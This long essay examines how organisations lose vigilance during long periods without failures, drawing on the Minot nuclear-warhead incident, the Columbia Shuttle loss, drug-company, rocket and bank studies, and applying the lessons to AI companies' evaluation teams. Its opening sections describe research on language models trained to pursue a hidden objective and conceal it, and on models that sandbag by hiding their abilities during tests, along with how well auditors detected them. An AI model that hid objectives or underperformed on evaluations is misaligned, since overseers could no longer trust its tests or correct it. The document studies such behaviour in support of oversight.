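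AI companies can plant a fault in a whole model. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to do whatever it believed the automated graders used in its training would reward, even when users would not want it. For example, the model might add chocolate to recipes that didn't call for it, because documents in its training data claimed that the graders rewarded chocolate. The researchers also trained the model not to reveal this objective.

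Four teams who did not know the objective then had three days to investigate the model. Three teams could examine its internal workings and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, as a customer would, and did not find it. This suggests that a company can weaken its ability to detect problems by restricting what evaluators may see, even if it keeps every evaluator.

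The UK's AI Security Institute ran a harder exercise with other researchers, reported by Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. Sandbagging is when a model hides its abilities during a test. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and another team of three or four people tried to identify the sandbaggers. After 160 person-hours, the testers had classified only one model correctly. They had missed one sandbagger and wrongly labeled the three other models as sandbaggers. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models further, they classified two of the five correctly, the same score they would have got by labeling every model a sandbagger.

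This exercise was more informative than Anthropic's because it included some models without a planted fault. If every model in an exercise has a fault, a team that always reports one gets a perfect score. Taylor and colleagues also found that training on a single worked example was enough to make the sandbagging models show their full abilities. But this training sometimes improved the models without a fault too, so it was better at removing sandbagging than at showing which models were doing it.

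A company that plants enough faults can estimate its detection rate without waiting for an accident. Ten would probably be enough to distinguish Evaluator A, who would find about nine, from Evaluator B, who would find about two. The exercises so far are too small to give a precise figure. If each team had only a 37% chance of success, three out of three would still succeed 5% of the time, so Anthropic's result is compatible with a detection rate not much above a third. Taylor and colleagues say their ten models, including five from a practice round, are too few for an estimate.

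Planting faulty transcripts takes much less work than planting whole faulty models. Suppose an evaluator reads 500 transcripts a week and the company has planted a fault in 2% of them. After ten weeks the evaluator has read 100 transcripts with planted faults. If they caught 75, their true detection rate is probably between 65% and 83%. If real failures happened once every ten years, it would take a thousand years to collect 100 of them.

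### How planted faults can mislead

Planted faults may be easier to find than real ones. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, screeners found a larger share of the planted threats than of the real items in covert tests. The researchers warn that a screener who finds 90% of planted images shouldn't be expected to find 90% of real threats. The evaluators in the two AI exercises probably had a further advantage, because they knew they were in an exercise and had little else to do. An evaluator who has read thousands of harmless transcripts since the last problem will be less suspicious. A more realistic test would slip a faulty model into the normal queue before a release without telling anyone on the evaluation team, much as airports do with covert tests.

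Practice may not help if the planted faults are unlike the real ones. In another experiment by Becker and colleagues, students looked for two rare targets, the letters T and O. When the planted targets were all the same letter, students got better at finding that letter but not the other. Eye tracking in a later experiment suggested that this happened because planted targets drew people's eyes towards things that looked like them. Evaluators who practise on models that sandbag might similarly get better at catching sandbagging but not at noticing a model that quietly weakens the code it writes. Varying the planted faults may help. In one of Wolfe's experiments, planted guns and knives improved detection of different guns and knives, but Becker and colleagues think it is still unclear how far the benefit spreads.

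Staff may also learn to recognise the test. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners to rate 600 planted images. The screeners judged that 34% looked wrong. Some showed a gun passing through another object, and others showed a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would hide it. A screener who learns to look for such flaws will score well without getting better at finding real weapons. Average scores rose over the four years that Buser and colleagues studied, but they couldn't tell whether the screeners had become more skilled or had seen the same images too often.

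The system can make screeners less careful. Buser and colleagues mention that a screener who learns that a suspicious bag contains no planted threat may wrongly assume that it contains no threat at all. An evaluator could make the opposite mistake and fail to treat a real failure as urgent because they suspect it was planted. The company can reduce this risk by having evaluators report every suspected fault in the same way and only then telling them which ones were planted.

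Someone also has to run the system properly. US government auditors complained in *Follow-up Audit of Deployment of Explosives Detection Equipment* (1999) that the Federal Aviation Administration had introduced threat image projection without controlling who could use its restricted passwords or giving enough guidance on its settings. At an AI company, a manager whose bonus depends on the detection rate should not be able to choose the planted faults.

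The planted faults also need to be replaced regularly. The European airport replaced at least 10% of its images every year, but AI faults may need replacing more often, because guns and knives change slowly while a new AI model may fail in ways that its predecessor could not. Inventing realistic new faults takes skill, and the company's own red team and safety researchers are probably the best people to do it. If the company has let them go during a lull, its remaining evaluators may keep getting excellent scores on faults from models that nobody uses any more.

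## Two long lulls: US nuclear bombers and the Space Shuttle

Military units can pass inspections even as their work gets worse, as the US Air Force found with its nuclear weapons. In fiscal years 2006 and 2007, its units passed all 18 inspections of how safely they handled these weapons. In August 2007, the crew of a B-52 bomber unknowingly flew six nuclear warheads from North Dakota to Louisiana.

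NASA's lull fell between two space shuttle disasters. It lost Challenger in 1986, flew 87 missions without losing another crew, and then lost Columbia in 2003. Both organisations became worse at catching rare failures during their quiet years, but they also had less money and different jobs. Investigators recorded enough detail to judge, at least roughly, how much of each decline came from the calm.

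### The bomber force after the Cold War

During the Cold War, Strategic Air Command ran both the Air Force's nuclear bombers and its land-based missiles. Its bombers stopped standing daily alert in September 1991, and the Air Force closed the command in June 1992. The bombers went to a new command whose leaders mostly had fighter backgrounds, and the missiles eventually went to the command responsible for space. The Air Force had not had a widely known accident with a nuclear weapon since 1980, when a missile exploded in its silo in Arkansas.

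Two official investigations, both published in 2008, described what happened next. The Defense Science Board, a group of outside advisers to the Pentagon, wrote the *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons*. The Secretary of Defense Task Force on DoD Nuclear Weapons Management wrote the *Report of the Secretary of Defense Task Force on DoD Nuclear Weapons*, usually called the Schlesinger report after the task force's chairman, the former defence secretary James Schlesinger.

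Nuclear work became a sideline in units with other priorities. B-52 crews and weapons handlers told the Defense Science Board that they typically spent between 5% and 20% of their time on it. At headquarters, the people who worked on it full time had much lower ranks than before:

| Organisation | Most senior person working mainly on nuclear weapons, 1990 | The same, 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Joint Staff | Two-star general or admiral | Colonel or navy captain |
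| Air Force headquarters | Two-star general | Colonel |
| Navy headquarters | One-star admiral | Mid-level civil servant |
| Command for long-range nuclear forces | Four-star general | Colonel or navy captain |

A colonel can see a problem as clearly as a general can, but has much less chance of getting money to fix it.

The Air Force also stopped producing nuclear experts. It decided that officers who started in missiles would spend the rest of their careers in space work, so few people with nuclear experience reached the middle and senior ranks. Bomber navigators with nuclear experience were promoted less often than those without it. According to the Schlesinger task force, the Air Force cut nuclear training and education almost to nothing. In 1992, each bomber crew in training flew ten nuclear practice missions and two conventional ones. By 2007, the course for new B-52 crews had no nuclear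 flights, only one simulator session, and its instructors weren't qualified for nuclear missions.

Inspectors lost experience too. Their average time in nuclear jobs fell from 8.5 years in 2003 to 4.9 years in 2007. Over the same period, the pass rate rose from five out of ten inspections to nine out of nine, though it fluctuated in between, with 14 of 15 passing in 2004 and 11 of 16 in 2005. Units may have improved, but the task force thought something was wrong with the inspections. Even the supposedly unannounced ones gave a unit 72 hours to prepare, whereas Strategic Air Command had given less than an hour.

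### Four skipped checks at Minot

In 2007, the Air Force was moving cruise missiles from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana, after removing their warheads. A B-52 carried 12 missiles at a time, on two racks of six. Before the flight on 30 August, staff at Minot replaced one of the racks on the movement plan with another whose parts would expire sooner. They didn't update the documents that the crews used daily, which still listed the original two racks, one of which still had its warheads.

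A missile with a warhead looks the same from outside as one without. Minot had once marked harmless racks with placards on several sides and orange cones around them, but by 2007 it used a single sheet of paper. That left four checks, which the Defense Science Board described in order:

1. The crew that opened the storage building should have checked every weapon inside before anyone did any other work. This takes about 45 minutes. To save time, crews had got into the habit of hitching up the trailer while the check was still going on. This crew didn't check properly and missed the warheads.
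2. The crew towing the trailer should have verified what was in the missiles before moving them, but didn't.
3. The crew chief at the aircraft should have verified it again before accepting the missiles, but didn't.
4. The aircrew should have checked every missile on both racks before taking off, but didn't.

At Barksdale, the towing crew followed the procedure and found the warheads. By then the Air Force had lost track of them for 36 hours, according to Kristensen's commentary for the Federation of American Scientists, *The Minot Investigations*.

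The four checks gave less protection than four independent checks would have, because all the crews believed that the missiles were harmless and each could assume that an earlier crew had looked. If the crews had acted independently and each had a 10% chance of skipping its check, all four would have skipped it once in 10,000 flights. The investigators also found that some people at the bases didn't think that "verify" meant physically checking.

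The Air Force had already stopped requiring crews who handled bomber weapons to sign a form and compare serial numbers at every handover, which was another safeguard lost. Crews handling missile warheads still did both, because those warheads regularly left the base, while bomber weapons moved only within it for exercises. These shortcuts were organisational drift, and for years none of them had visibly done any harm.

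The crew at Barksdale had lived through the same calm as the crews at Minot and still did the required check. The written procedure was therefore good enough to catch the mistake when a crew followed it. One careful crew doesn't show that Barksdale was better run, though, since nobody knows how often its crews had skipped the same check on other days.

### Warnings in 1995, 1998 and 2006

The Pentagon had known about the decline for more than a decade. In 1995, an advisory committee on nuclear safety found that bomber units were still proud and highly competent, with plenty of experienced people. It warned that this experience would soon disappear unless the Air Force deliberately renewed it, because new commanders and crews would have no background in nuclear work.

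By 1998, another panel saw few reasons for talented people to choose a nuclear career. It found a widespread belief in both the Air Force and the Navy that such careers no longer had a future. It also noted that the command in charge of the bombers had suspended its nuclear readiness inspections for three years. In 2006, a third panel described the attention senior Pentagon officials gave to managing nuclear weapons as "minimal at best".

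These three belonged to a much larger set of reports that raised similar concerns. The Defense Science Board found that senior officials seemed to welcome the reports but carried out very few of the recommendations with lasting effect. The 1995 warning was impressive because it identified staff turnover as the mechanism and predicted what would follow. None of the three predicted that somebody would load the wrong missiles. A busy official could agree with all of them and still see no particular reason to act that year.

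### How much of the Air Force's decline came from calm

The Schlesinger task force thought calm alone could do harm. It wrote that "long uneventful periods of successful deterrence can have a corrosive effect on vigilance" unless leaders keep people motivated and hold frequent exercises. The Air Force had not held a large nuclear exercise covering the whole process since 1995.

But by 1992 the bomber force had already been through decades of successful deterrence, and the Defense Science Board thought it had done its job competently all that time. The board listed eight changes that contributed to the later decline, including the end of the Cold War, a smaller nuclear force, the closure of Strategic Air Command, cuts to headquarters staff, and the demands of other military operations. A lack of nuclear accidents was not on the list. The board added that most of these changes were made for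 good reasons, and that the damage came from their combined effect.

Money had a large effect too. The budget for strategic forces fell by about 65% in real terms between 1990 and 2007. One unit that maintained nuclear weapons went from 94 posts to 33, partly because the Air Force had retired a weapon. A later study found that the cuts had gone too far.

The missile force helps separate the effect of calm from the other causes. Its crews went through the same years without an accident or a nuclear war, but they had no other mission, while bomber crews also trained for and fought conventional wars. The Defense Science Board found that the missile force "remained tightly focused" on its job. If calm had been the main cause, missile crews should have declined at least as much as bomber crews, because their work was even less eventful.

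The missile force had its own problems, however. In 2006, the military supply system sent four parts of nuclear missiles to Taiwan instead of helicopter batteries, and didn't properly recover them until March 2008. Supply staff, not missile crews, made that mistake, but the Schlesinger task force also mentioned a recent incident in which the Air Force had mishandled code components for its missiles, which it learned about only from the press.

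The collapse of the Soviet Union was far stronger evidence than a few quiet years that nuclear war had become less likely, so officials could reasonably pay less attention to it. But the collapse gave them very little evidence about the danger of losing track of a warhead. The United States planned to go from more than 9,000 deployed strategic warheads in the late 1980s to no more than 2,200 by 2012, a cut of about three-quarters. The number of types of nuclear system in the Air Force fell by only about a third, so its staff had nearly as much to know as before. An AI company could make the same mistake if it had good evidence that its models won't help terrorists and responded by cutting the team that checks whether the models deceive users.

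Calm seems to have mattered most in how officials responded to warnings. Between 1995 and 2006, the Pentagon received much the same advice several times and did little with it. Within about a year of the Minot flight, the Air Force was tracking more than 180 corrective actions. The advice had hardly changed, but now there had been an embarrassing failure that the public knew about.

Kristensen thinks the nuclear mission declined because nuclear weapons had become less central to American security and foreign policy, and that some of the mission should be open to reconsideration. He thinks the Minot incident helped people who wanted to revive it. He mainly criticizes the second Schlesinger report, published later in 2008. He found many of its recommendations reasonable, but it also called for replacing ageing nuclear weapons and defended keeping about 200 American nuclear bombs in Europe,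 which have little to do with checking what is on a rack of missiles.

He has a point. The first Schlesinger report also went beyond safe handling and argued for a stronger nuclear bomber force, so its account of a neglected mission deserves some suspicion. But the skipped checks, lower ranks and missing training flights are facts, whatever one thinks of nuclear weapons. And as the Defense Science Board argued, a country that keeps such weapons has to look after them, even if it no longer expects to need them. AI safety researchers will probably face similar suspicion if they investigate an AI failure and conclude that companies should hire more AI safety researchers.

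### Repairs after 2008 and the cheating scandal

In June 2008 the defence secretary, Robert Gates, forced out both the Air Force's civilian head and its top general, a severe response by military standards. The Air Force then reversed two of the main causes of the decline. In 2009 it created Global Strike Command, which brought the nuclear bombers and missiles back together. It later gave missile officers their own career field, so they no longer had to move into space work to advance.

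They did not prevent the next scandal. In January 2014 the Air Force revealed that missile officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had been sharing the answers to their monthly proficiency tests. Investigators had discovered the cheating by accident while looking into drug use. The Air Force eventually implicated dozens of officers and removed nine commanders. The pass mark was 90%, but commanders used the scores to help decide whom to promote, so officers felt they needed 100%.

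The cheating happened in the force that the Defense Science Board had described as tightly focused. The board may have missed something, or morale may have worsened later. Either way, a dedicated command with plenty of attention from Washington still had no reliable measure of what its officers knew. Neglect alone doesn't explain the scandal, because commanders who cared a great deal about the results pressured officers to get perfect scores.

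In *Missileer*, the missile officer George Chapman (2017) traces some of his colleagues' frustration to the job itself. He writes that waiting for an order that should never come has frustrated crews since the 1950s, so reorganisation could only partly relieve that frustration. He thinks the changes were promising but did not rule out future neglect. The Air Force put a four-star general in charge of Global Strike Command only in 2015, after the scandal had embarrassed it again.

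### The Shuttle between Challenger and Columbia

NASA spent 32 months redesigning the Shuttle's booster rockets before flying again in September 1988, and it set up a new safety office at its headquarters. The commission that investigated Challenger had wanted this office to have direct authority over safety throughout the agency, but NASA never gave it that authority. In 1990, GAO found that the safety offices at NASA's space centres still got most of their money from the projects they were supposed to check. So part of the weakness that investigators found in 2003 predated the lull.

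The extra caution didn't last long. In early 1991, less than three years after flights resumed, NASA announced it would cut the Shuttle's budget by 3–5% a year for five years. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) attributes the cuts to a feeling that NASA had gone too far after Challenger, and that layers of inspections had made its safety programme bloated and expensive.

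Other pressures soon became much stronger. The end of the Cold War removed NASA's best argument for funding, competition with the Soviet Union. The agency kept all its main projects and tried to run them more cheaply. In 1994 the White House budget office insisted that any overspending on the International Space Station come out of the budget for human space flight, where the Shuttle was the only other large programme. Over about a decade, the Shuttle's budget lost 40% of its purchasing power, compared with 13% for NASA as a whole.

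Most of the savings came from cutting jobs:

| People working on the Shuttle | 1993 | 1995 | 1999 | 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA employees | 3,781 | 2,959 | 1,777 | 1,718 |
| Contractors' employees | 26,310 | 22,387 | 16,291 | 15,744 |
| Total | 30,091 | 25,346 | 18,068 | 17,462 |

These figures from the Columbia board agree with GAO's *Space Shuttle* (2000), which reported that the number of NASA's own employees fell by 40% between 1995 and 1999, from about 3,000 to 1,800. The number of contractors' employees fell by 27% over the same period. Government Executive's *Previous NASA job cuts had threatened shuttle safety* later described GAO's figures for NASA employees as a drop of about a third, which is too low.

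The cuts left the programme short of expertise. GAO told Congress in March 2000 that many critical areas had only one qualified person. In NASA's human space flight office, more than twice as many employees were over 60 as under 30. Staff were missing training courses and giving up leave, and more of them were seeking help for stress.

NASA noticed this before it lost Columbia. It stopped the cuts in December 1999 and planned to add 95 people in 2000 and another 278 in 2001. But new engineers needed at least two years of training, and GAO's *Space Shuttle Safety* found in 2001 that NASA had still not fully staffed some areas critical to safety. The board's table shows no lasting increase in staff by 2002. Presumably people left about as fast as NASA could assign new ones to the Shuttle.

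### Who checked the Shuttle

NASA also changed who was responsible for finding mistakes. In March 1995, a committee led by Christopher Kraft, a veteran of the early space programme, called the Shuttle "a mature and reliable system". It recommended handing operations to a single contractor and cutting the safety staff. It believed NASA could do this without reducing safety.

The Shuttle had then made just over 40 safe flights since Challenger. By the rule of three, that record was still consistent with losing a Shuttle every 14 flights on average. In 1989, a research office of the US Congress had estimated that between 97% and 99% of flights would succeed. If NASA had initially thought a 1% and a 2% risk per flight equally likely, 42 safe flights should have lowered its average estimate only from 1.5% to 1.4%. The flights alone gave little reason to call the Shuttle mature, though NASA had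 also redesigned the boosters.

NASA's outside safety panel said in May 1995 that calling the Shuttle mature "smacks of a complacency which may lead to serious mishaps". NASA had always used two teams of engineers to prepare a Shuttle for launch, one of its own and one from the contractor, so that each could catch the other's mistakes. That August, José Garcia, a senior engineer at the Kennedy Space Center, wrote to President Clinton that this system was the most important reason for the Shuttle's success, and that removing it to save money was the biggest threat to crews since Challenger.

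NASA went ahead, and in October 1996 the contractor United Space Alliance began taking over most Shuttle operations, including many safety inspections that NASA staff had done. The company kept 35% of any money it saved, although it had to meet safety targets before it could earn performance fees. NASA cut the number of mandatory inspections by more than half and relied more on reviewing the contractor's work than on checking the Shuttle itself. The Columbia board found that safety careers had lost prestige and that the Shuttle programme now decided for itself how much safety oversight it needed.

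In November 1996 the safety panel concluded that the changes had not created unacceptable risks. Earlier reviews had also found that NASA could cut jobs safely, and some of the cuts probably did remove waste. But the people who knew most about the Shuttle were moving to other jobs, and the effects took several years to appear.

One of those who left was Bryan O'Connor, who ran the Shuttle programme from NASA's headquarters. NASA had moved control there from the Johnson Space Center in Houston after Challenger, and in 1996 it decided to move control back. O'Connor argued that the existing arrangement had worked for ten years "without a mishap", so NASA had no reason to change it. NASA's head, Daniel Goldin, listened to him several times and then overruled him, and O'Connor resigned. Kraft's committee had also cited the Shuttle's clean record, but as a reason to reduce oversight, and the record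 alone couldn't show who was right.

### The foam strike and the pictures nobody took

Columbia took off on 16 January 2003. Shortly afterwards, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. NASA staff spotted the impact on film the next day. Foam had hit Shuttles for 22 years, and managers had come to treat it as a maintenance problem, which is a classic example of the normalization of deviance.

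In a near miss on a flight three months earlier, in October 2002, a large piece of foam had dented a box of electronics on one of the boosters. Before the next launch, managers justified flying partly by saying that foam had never endangered a Shuttle. O'Connor, one of NASA's most cautious people, had returned as its head of safety in 2002, before the accident. He sensibly asked for an assessment of the hazard, but the flight went ahead.

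On 21 January, with Columbia in orbit, Linda Ham, the manager who chaired its mission team, looked up that justification. In an email that the Columbia board later published, she summarised it as 112 flights without serious damage from foam, and therefore no added risk, and wrote that the "Rationale was lousy then and still is". The rule of three supports her doubt, since 112 flights without such damage are still compatible with one serious case in every 37 flights. But she was mainly worried about the next mission. If the reasoning was wrong, NASA would have to delay that launch, and with it an important deadline for the space station. She had told a meeting that there wasn't much anyone could do about Columbia.

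The engineers who assessed the damage were less sure. They used a computer model called Crater, which NASA had tested only with pieces of up to 3 cubic inches. They estimated the foam at about 1,200 cubic inches, 400 times as large. The engineer who ran the model had used it only twice before. More experienced colleagues in California had done or supervised this work, but the contractor Boeing had just finished moving it to Houston, and this was the first flight without them. Crater predicted that the foam had gone through the heat-resistant tiles. The engineers discounted this result because the model usually overestimated damage from small pieces.

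Engineers wanted pictures of Columbia's wing to be certain about the damage. On 19 January Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer, emailed to ask whether the crew would be inspecting it, but received no answer. The next day the damage team agreed to seek images from ground-based equipment. Managers cancelled an inquiry that had already reached the Defense Department and never authorised the pictures. According to the Columbia board, programme leaders spent at least as much time on whether people had followed the proper channels as on why anyone wanted a picture.

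Columbia broke apart on 1 February as it returned to Earth, killing all seven people on board. At the board's request, NASA later studied whether it could have saved them. It concluded that another Shuttle, Atlantis, might have reached them in time if managers had recognised the damage early enough.

People at Minot didn't look, while people at NASA looked and saw the impact within a day but couldn't get anyone to act. More engineers might have produced a better analysis, but the people who wanted pictures would still have needed permission from managers who had already decided that foam was harmless.

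### What calm explains in the Shuttle's case

Money and politics explain most of the job cuts. NASA cut its whole workforce by about a quarter in the 1990s, including people who did not work on the Shuttle. Politicians of both parties wanted to balance the budget and give more government work to private companies. Goldin also wanted to free NASA's engineers to finish the space station and prepare for Mars. These pressures would have existed even if the Shuttle had kept having accidents, though Congress would have found deep cuts much harder to defend soon after another disaster.

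The calm better explains how NASA justified its decisions. The first savings, in 1991, came from a belief that the response to Challenger had been excessive. Kraft's committee relied on the Shuttle's maturity when it recommended fewer checks, and managers cited 112 flights as evidence that foam was safe. In each case, people took a fairly short run of good results as proof that the danger was small.

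The reason the cuts ended is less clear. In July 1999, a Shuttle had a short circuit and a fuel leak during the same launch. Goldin ordered an independent review, which warned against "success-engendered safety optimism", and the job cuts stopped that December. The two near misses seem to have ended the lull, but NASA was also planning to go from four flights a year to nine, so it would have needed more staff anyway.

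Managers also drew too narrow a lesson from Challenger. They remembered that a booster had destroyed it, so they watched the engines and boosters closely, and this made them less worried about foam.

Other organisations have had longer calms without a known decline. By 2003, the US Navy had run nuclear reactors on its ships for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The rule of three puts the upper limit on the risk of an accident at about 0.05% per reactor per year, so this record is much stronger evidence of safety than 87 Shuttle flights. The Columbia board chose the programme as a model because of its success, so although the example shows that a long calm need not end in decline, it can't show how often a long calm is harmless.

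The people who ran the Navy's reactors didn't wait for an accident of their own to learn from. Their director served for at least eight years, and they recorded the reasons for every technical requirement so that later managers could see why a rule existed before dropping it. When nobody disagreed with a proposal, managers had to look for its weaknesses themselves. From 1996, they taught more than 5,000 staff about NASA's loss of Challenger.

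## What studies of many organisations found

Investigators examined Minot and the Space Shuttle because something had gone wrong. Like the disasters that Barkett and colleagues compared, these cases can't show how often neglect ends in failure.

Suppose 100 careful companies each have a 1% chance of a serious failure every year, and 100 neglectful ones each have a 3% chance. Over ten years, about 10 of the careful companies and 26 of the neglectful ones will have a failure, while the other 74 neglectful ones will have none. Someone who studied only the 36 companies that had failures would find neglect at most of them and might wrongly conclude that neglect usually ends in disaster.

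To measure how much more often neglectful companies fail than careful ones, researchers need data on many companies, including those that didn't fail. With only ten companies of each kind, they should expect one failure among the careful companies and two or three among the neglectful ones, a gap that could easily be due to chance. There are too few leading AI companies for such a comparison, so the best evidence comes from industries with many organisations and good records, such as drugs, rockets and banking.

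### How attention to safety fades

Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015), in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, developed a theory from NASA's two Shuttle disasters and then tested it on drug companies. In their theory, a serious error makes an organisation focus more on safety and less on other goals, such as innovation. This focus fades over time, the organisation returns to its other goals, and the next error follows.

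The study covered all 146 companies that introduced a drug approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) between 1997 and 2004. Of these, 48 had a serious error during that time, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes*. Serious errors included withdrawing a drug for safety reasons, failing to get a new drug approved, and having to add a boxed warning, the FDA's most prominent kind, to a drug's label.

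After an error, companies applied for significantly fewer patents, tested drugs more and published more articles connected to new clinical trials. Both the fall in patents and the rise in testing then faded, as Polidoro explained in an article summarised in Becker's Hospital Review's *After catastrophic failure, why don't some organizations learn?*

Patents and trials are rough measures of what managers care about. If the FDA turns down a drug, the company may have to run another trial to get it approved, whatever its managers think about safety. Once the FDA has the results it needs, testing falls again. A company that withdraws a profitable drug also has less money for research, so it may file fewer patents. The same rise and fall could therefore happen without any change in managers' attitudes.

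Even if attention did fade, it may only have returned to its earlier level. A company that doubled its testing after an error and halved it five years later would look forgetful, but it would be testing as much as before the error. The worry about calm periods is that attention falls too low, which is harder to show than that it falls. Polidoro doesn't think safety should always come first, since companies have to balance it against other goals, but he warns that a period without serious errors doesn't justify giving safety less attention.

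The researchers also suggest reasons why organisations forget, including staff turnover, complacency, reorganisation and new executives. Counts of patents and trials can't show which of these mattered most.

Something similar seems to happen in drug factories, even without a disaster. In *Decay, shock, and renewal*, Anand, Gray and Siemsen (2012) studied repeated FDA inspections of plants around the world and found that plants commonly followed their quality routines less closely over time, and that an inspection halted this decay. The decay was much worse at some plants than at others. According to the University of Illinois News Bureau, the problem was pervasive despite strict regulation.

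A later *Erratum* to the paper shows that the researchers measured the time since the last inspection on a logarithmic scale. This assumes that each doubling of the gap has the same effect, so going from one year to two does as much damage as going from two to four. If the assumption is right, discipline at a plant declines fastest soon after an inspection.

The main difficulty is that inspectors who arrive after four years may have four years of records to read, so they could find more violations than after one year even if the plant's work had not got worse. The FDA also chooses which plants to visit. If it returns sooner to those it distrusts, the plants with long gaps will tend to be the better ones, and the true decline may be larger than the measured one.

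### Whether organisations learn from failure

People can forget the lessons of a failure during a lull only if they learned them in the first place. Madsen and Desai used rocket launches to test whether organisations learn from failure in *Failing to Learn?* (2010). The data covered more than 4,600 launches, 426 of them failures, in nine countries from 1957 to 2004, according to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*. Organisations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail later than those that had not. After a year, organisations retained 89% of what they had learned from failures but only 34% of what they had learned from successes.

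If those rates stayed constant, an organisation would lose half of what it learned from a failure in about six years, and half of what it learned from a success in about eight months. After 17 years, the time between the two Shuttle disasters, it would still have 14% of what it learned from the first.

These percentages are less reliable than they look. Madsen and Desai estimated "knowledge" from how well an organisation's past launches predicted its later ones, not by testing what engineers remembered. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* identifies a serious problem with the usual way of making such estimates.

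The usual method predicts whether an attempt will fail from the numbers of earlier successes and failures. If a rocket fails at random once in every 100 launches, the count of successes climbs between failures while the count of failures stays the same. Each failure therefore comes when the count of successes is at its highest since the previous failure. This makes it look as though successes lead to failure and failures prevent it, although the rocket has not changed.

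The researchers who found this problem tried the usual method on 1,000 sets of random data, and it very often showed statistically significant learning where there was none. They then studied about 112,000 liver transplants in the United States. With the usual method, hospitals seemed to learn from their patients' deaths, but the effect was only about half as large as in comparable random data. When the researchers looked only at the most recent operations, they found little evidence of learning. If one patient died within a day of surgery, the next patient at the same hospital was about 0.7 percentage points more likely to die that soon, on top of a usual risk of about 1%.

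*Failing to Learn?* used the usual method, but its other statistical controls may have reduced the problem, so the criticism doesn't refute it. Survival may also have skewed its results, because launch programmes that kept failing may have closed, leaving those that had learned. According to the University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010), Madsen and Desai found little significant learning from success but accept that organisations in other industries may learn from it.

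Evidence from banks also gives reason to doubt that organisations reliably learn from failure. Russia's 1998 financial crisis caused many banks heavy losses. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, found that the American banks with the worst losses did not strengthen their controls more than other banks afterwards. Those banks had weaker controls than others of similar size from 1999 to 2009. Banks in general tightened their controls in 2000, but a new banking law may have been part of the reason.

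### Whether strong risk officers make a difference

A bank's chief risk officer is responsible for limiting risk across the bank and has to restrain colleagues who earn bonuses by taking risks. The job is in some ways like running an AI company's evaluation team. Ellul and Yerramilli studied whether banks with stronger risk management did better in the 2007–2008 financial crisis.

Their sample was 72 large American banks and financial groups, which together held 78% of the country's banking assets. They gave each one a score based on six things:

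- whether it had a chief risk officer
- whether this person was an executive officer
- whether this person was among the bank's five best-paid executives
- how this person's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether the board's risk committee included an independent director with financial experience
- whether that committee met more often than average.

Banks that scored higher in 2005 and 2006 had fewer bad loans, higher profits and better share returns during the crisis. They also had lower "tail risk", which is the average loss on a bank's shares on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. A bank that scored one standard deviation higher had about 11% lower tail risk. Over the whole period from 1995 to 2010, the difference was 5% or 13%, depending on the method. A bank whose shares would have lost 4.7% on an average bad day would have lost 4.4% or 4.1% instead, a modest improvement.

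The score was far from a perfect guide to how individual banks fared. Citigroup, which needed a government rescue, scored 0.48, while JPMorgan Chase, which came through the crisis much better, scored 1.18. But Wachovia scored 0.83, well above the average of about 0.67, and still had to sell itself to a rival in 2008.

Cautious banks might both appoint powerful risk officers and make safer loans, without the first causing the second. Ellul and Yerramilli therefore compared each bank with itself over time, which rules out lasting differences between banks as an explanation. They also predicted each bank's score from how much other banks of its size had strengthened their controls after 1998, since those banks' decisions shouldn't directly affect its own risk. Higher scores still went with lower risk. The researchers think strong controls do restrain risk-taking, but that changes in a bank's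 appetite for risk probably explain part of the result.

An analysis that tried to separate the risk officer's relative pay from the quality of the board's oversight found that oversight better predicted bad loans, tail risk and share returns in the crisis. A senior risk officer may therefore achieve little unless the board listens.

The study also shows how risk officers' standing changed during the calm years before the crisis:

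| | 1999 | 2003 | 2007 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banks with a chief risk officer | 61% | 91% | 97% | 100% |
| Banks where this person was an executive officer | 41% | 55% | 49% | 65% |
| Banks where this person was among the five best paid | 27% | 32% | 28% | 44% |
| Risk officer's pay as a share of the chief executive's | 26% | 35% | 26% | 31% |

Between 2003 and 2007, more banks had a risk officer, but fewer of these officers were executives, and their pay fell relative to the chief executive's. This is what you would expect if the capacity to warn of risks declined while the number of safety posts grew. The officers' standing rose again after the financial crisis.

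But the figures are too rough to prove it. The mix of banks changed from year to year. The pay measure leaves out the risk officer's shares and options, so it could fall only because chief executives were earning more. Banks had to publish pay only for their five best-paid executives, so the researchers had to estimate it for most risk officers. The average score was still much higher in 2007 than in 1999, so any decline had reversed only a small part of the earlier improvement.

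Investors gave banks little encouragement to keep strong controls during the calm. Banks that scored higher on controls had better share returns in 2007 and 2008 but not in other years. However, their return on assets was higher over the whole period, so strong controls don't seem to have reduced profits.

### Why neglect so often goes unpunished

Companies that sacrifice their future to meet quarterly profit targets often perform well, despite decades of complaints about the practice. In a survey of chief executives and finance chiefs, 78% admitted giving up some long-term value for smoother earnings. Rahmandad, Repenning and Henderson (2014) used a mathematical model in *Making the Numbers?* to explain why this only occasionally ends in disaster.

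The model adds a tipping point to the capability trap. Ideally, a company would put half its effort into earning revenue now and half into maintaining its capability, but managers who care about the next quarter move effort from upkeep to revenue when revenue falls short. Apart from temporary shocks, the share of effort that goes to revenue is

0.5 × (C\*/C)^(γ − 1),

up to a maximum of 100%. C is the company's capability, C\* is the ideal level, and γ measures how strongly managers react to a shortfall in revenue.

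When γ = 1.5 and capability has fallen to 50% of the ideal, managers put 71% of the company's effort into revenue and 29% into upkeep. Maintaining this reduced capability takes only 25%, so the company gradually recovers. At the same γ, if capability has fallen to 30% of the ideal, managers put only 9% into upkeep when the company needs 15%. Capability then keeps falling, managers take still more effort away from upkeep, and the company eventually fails.

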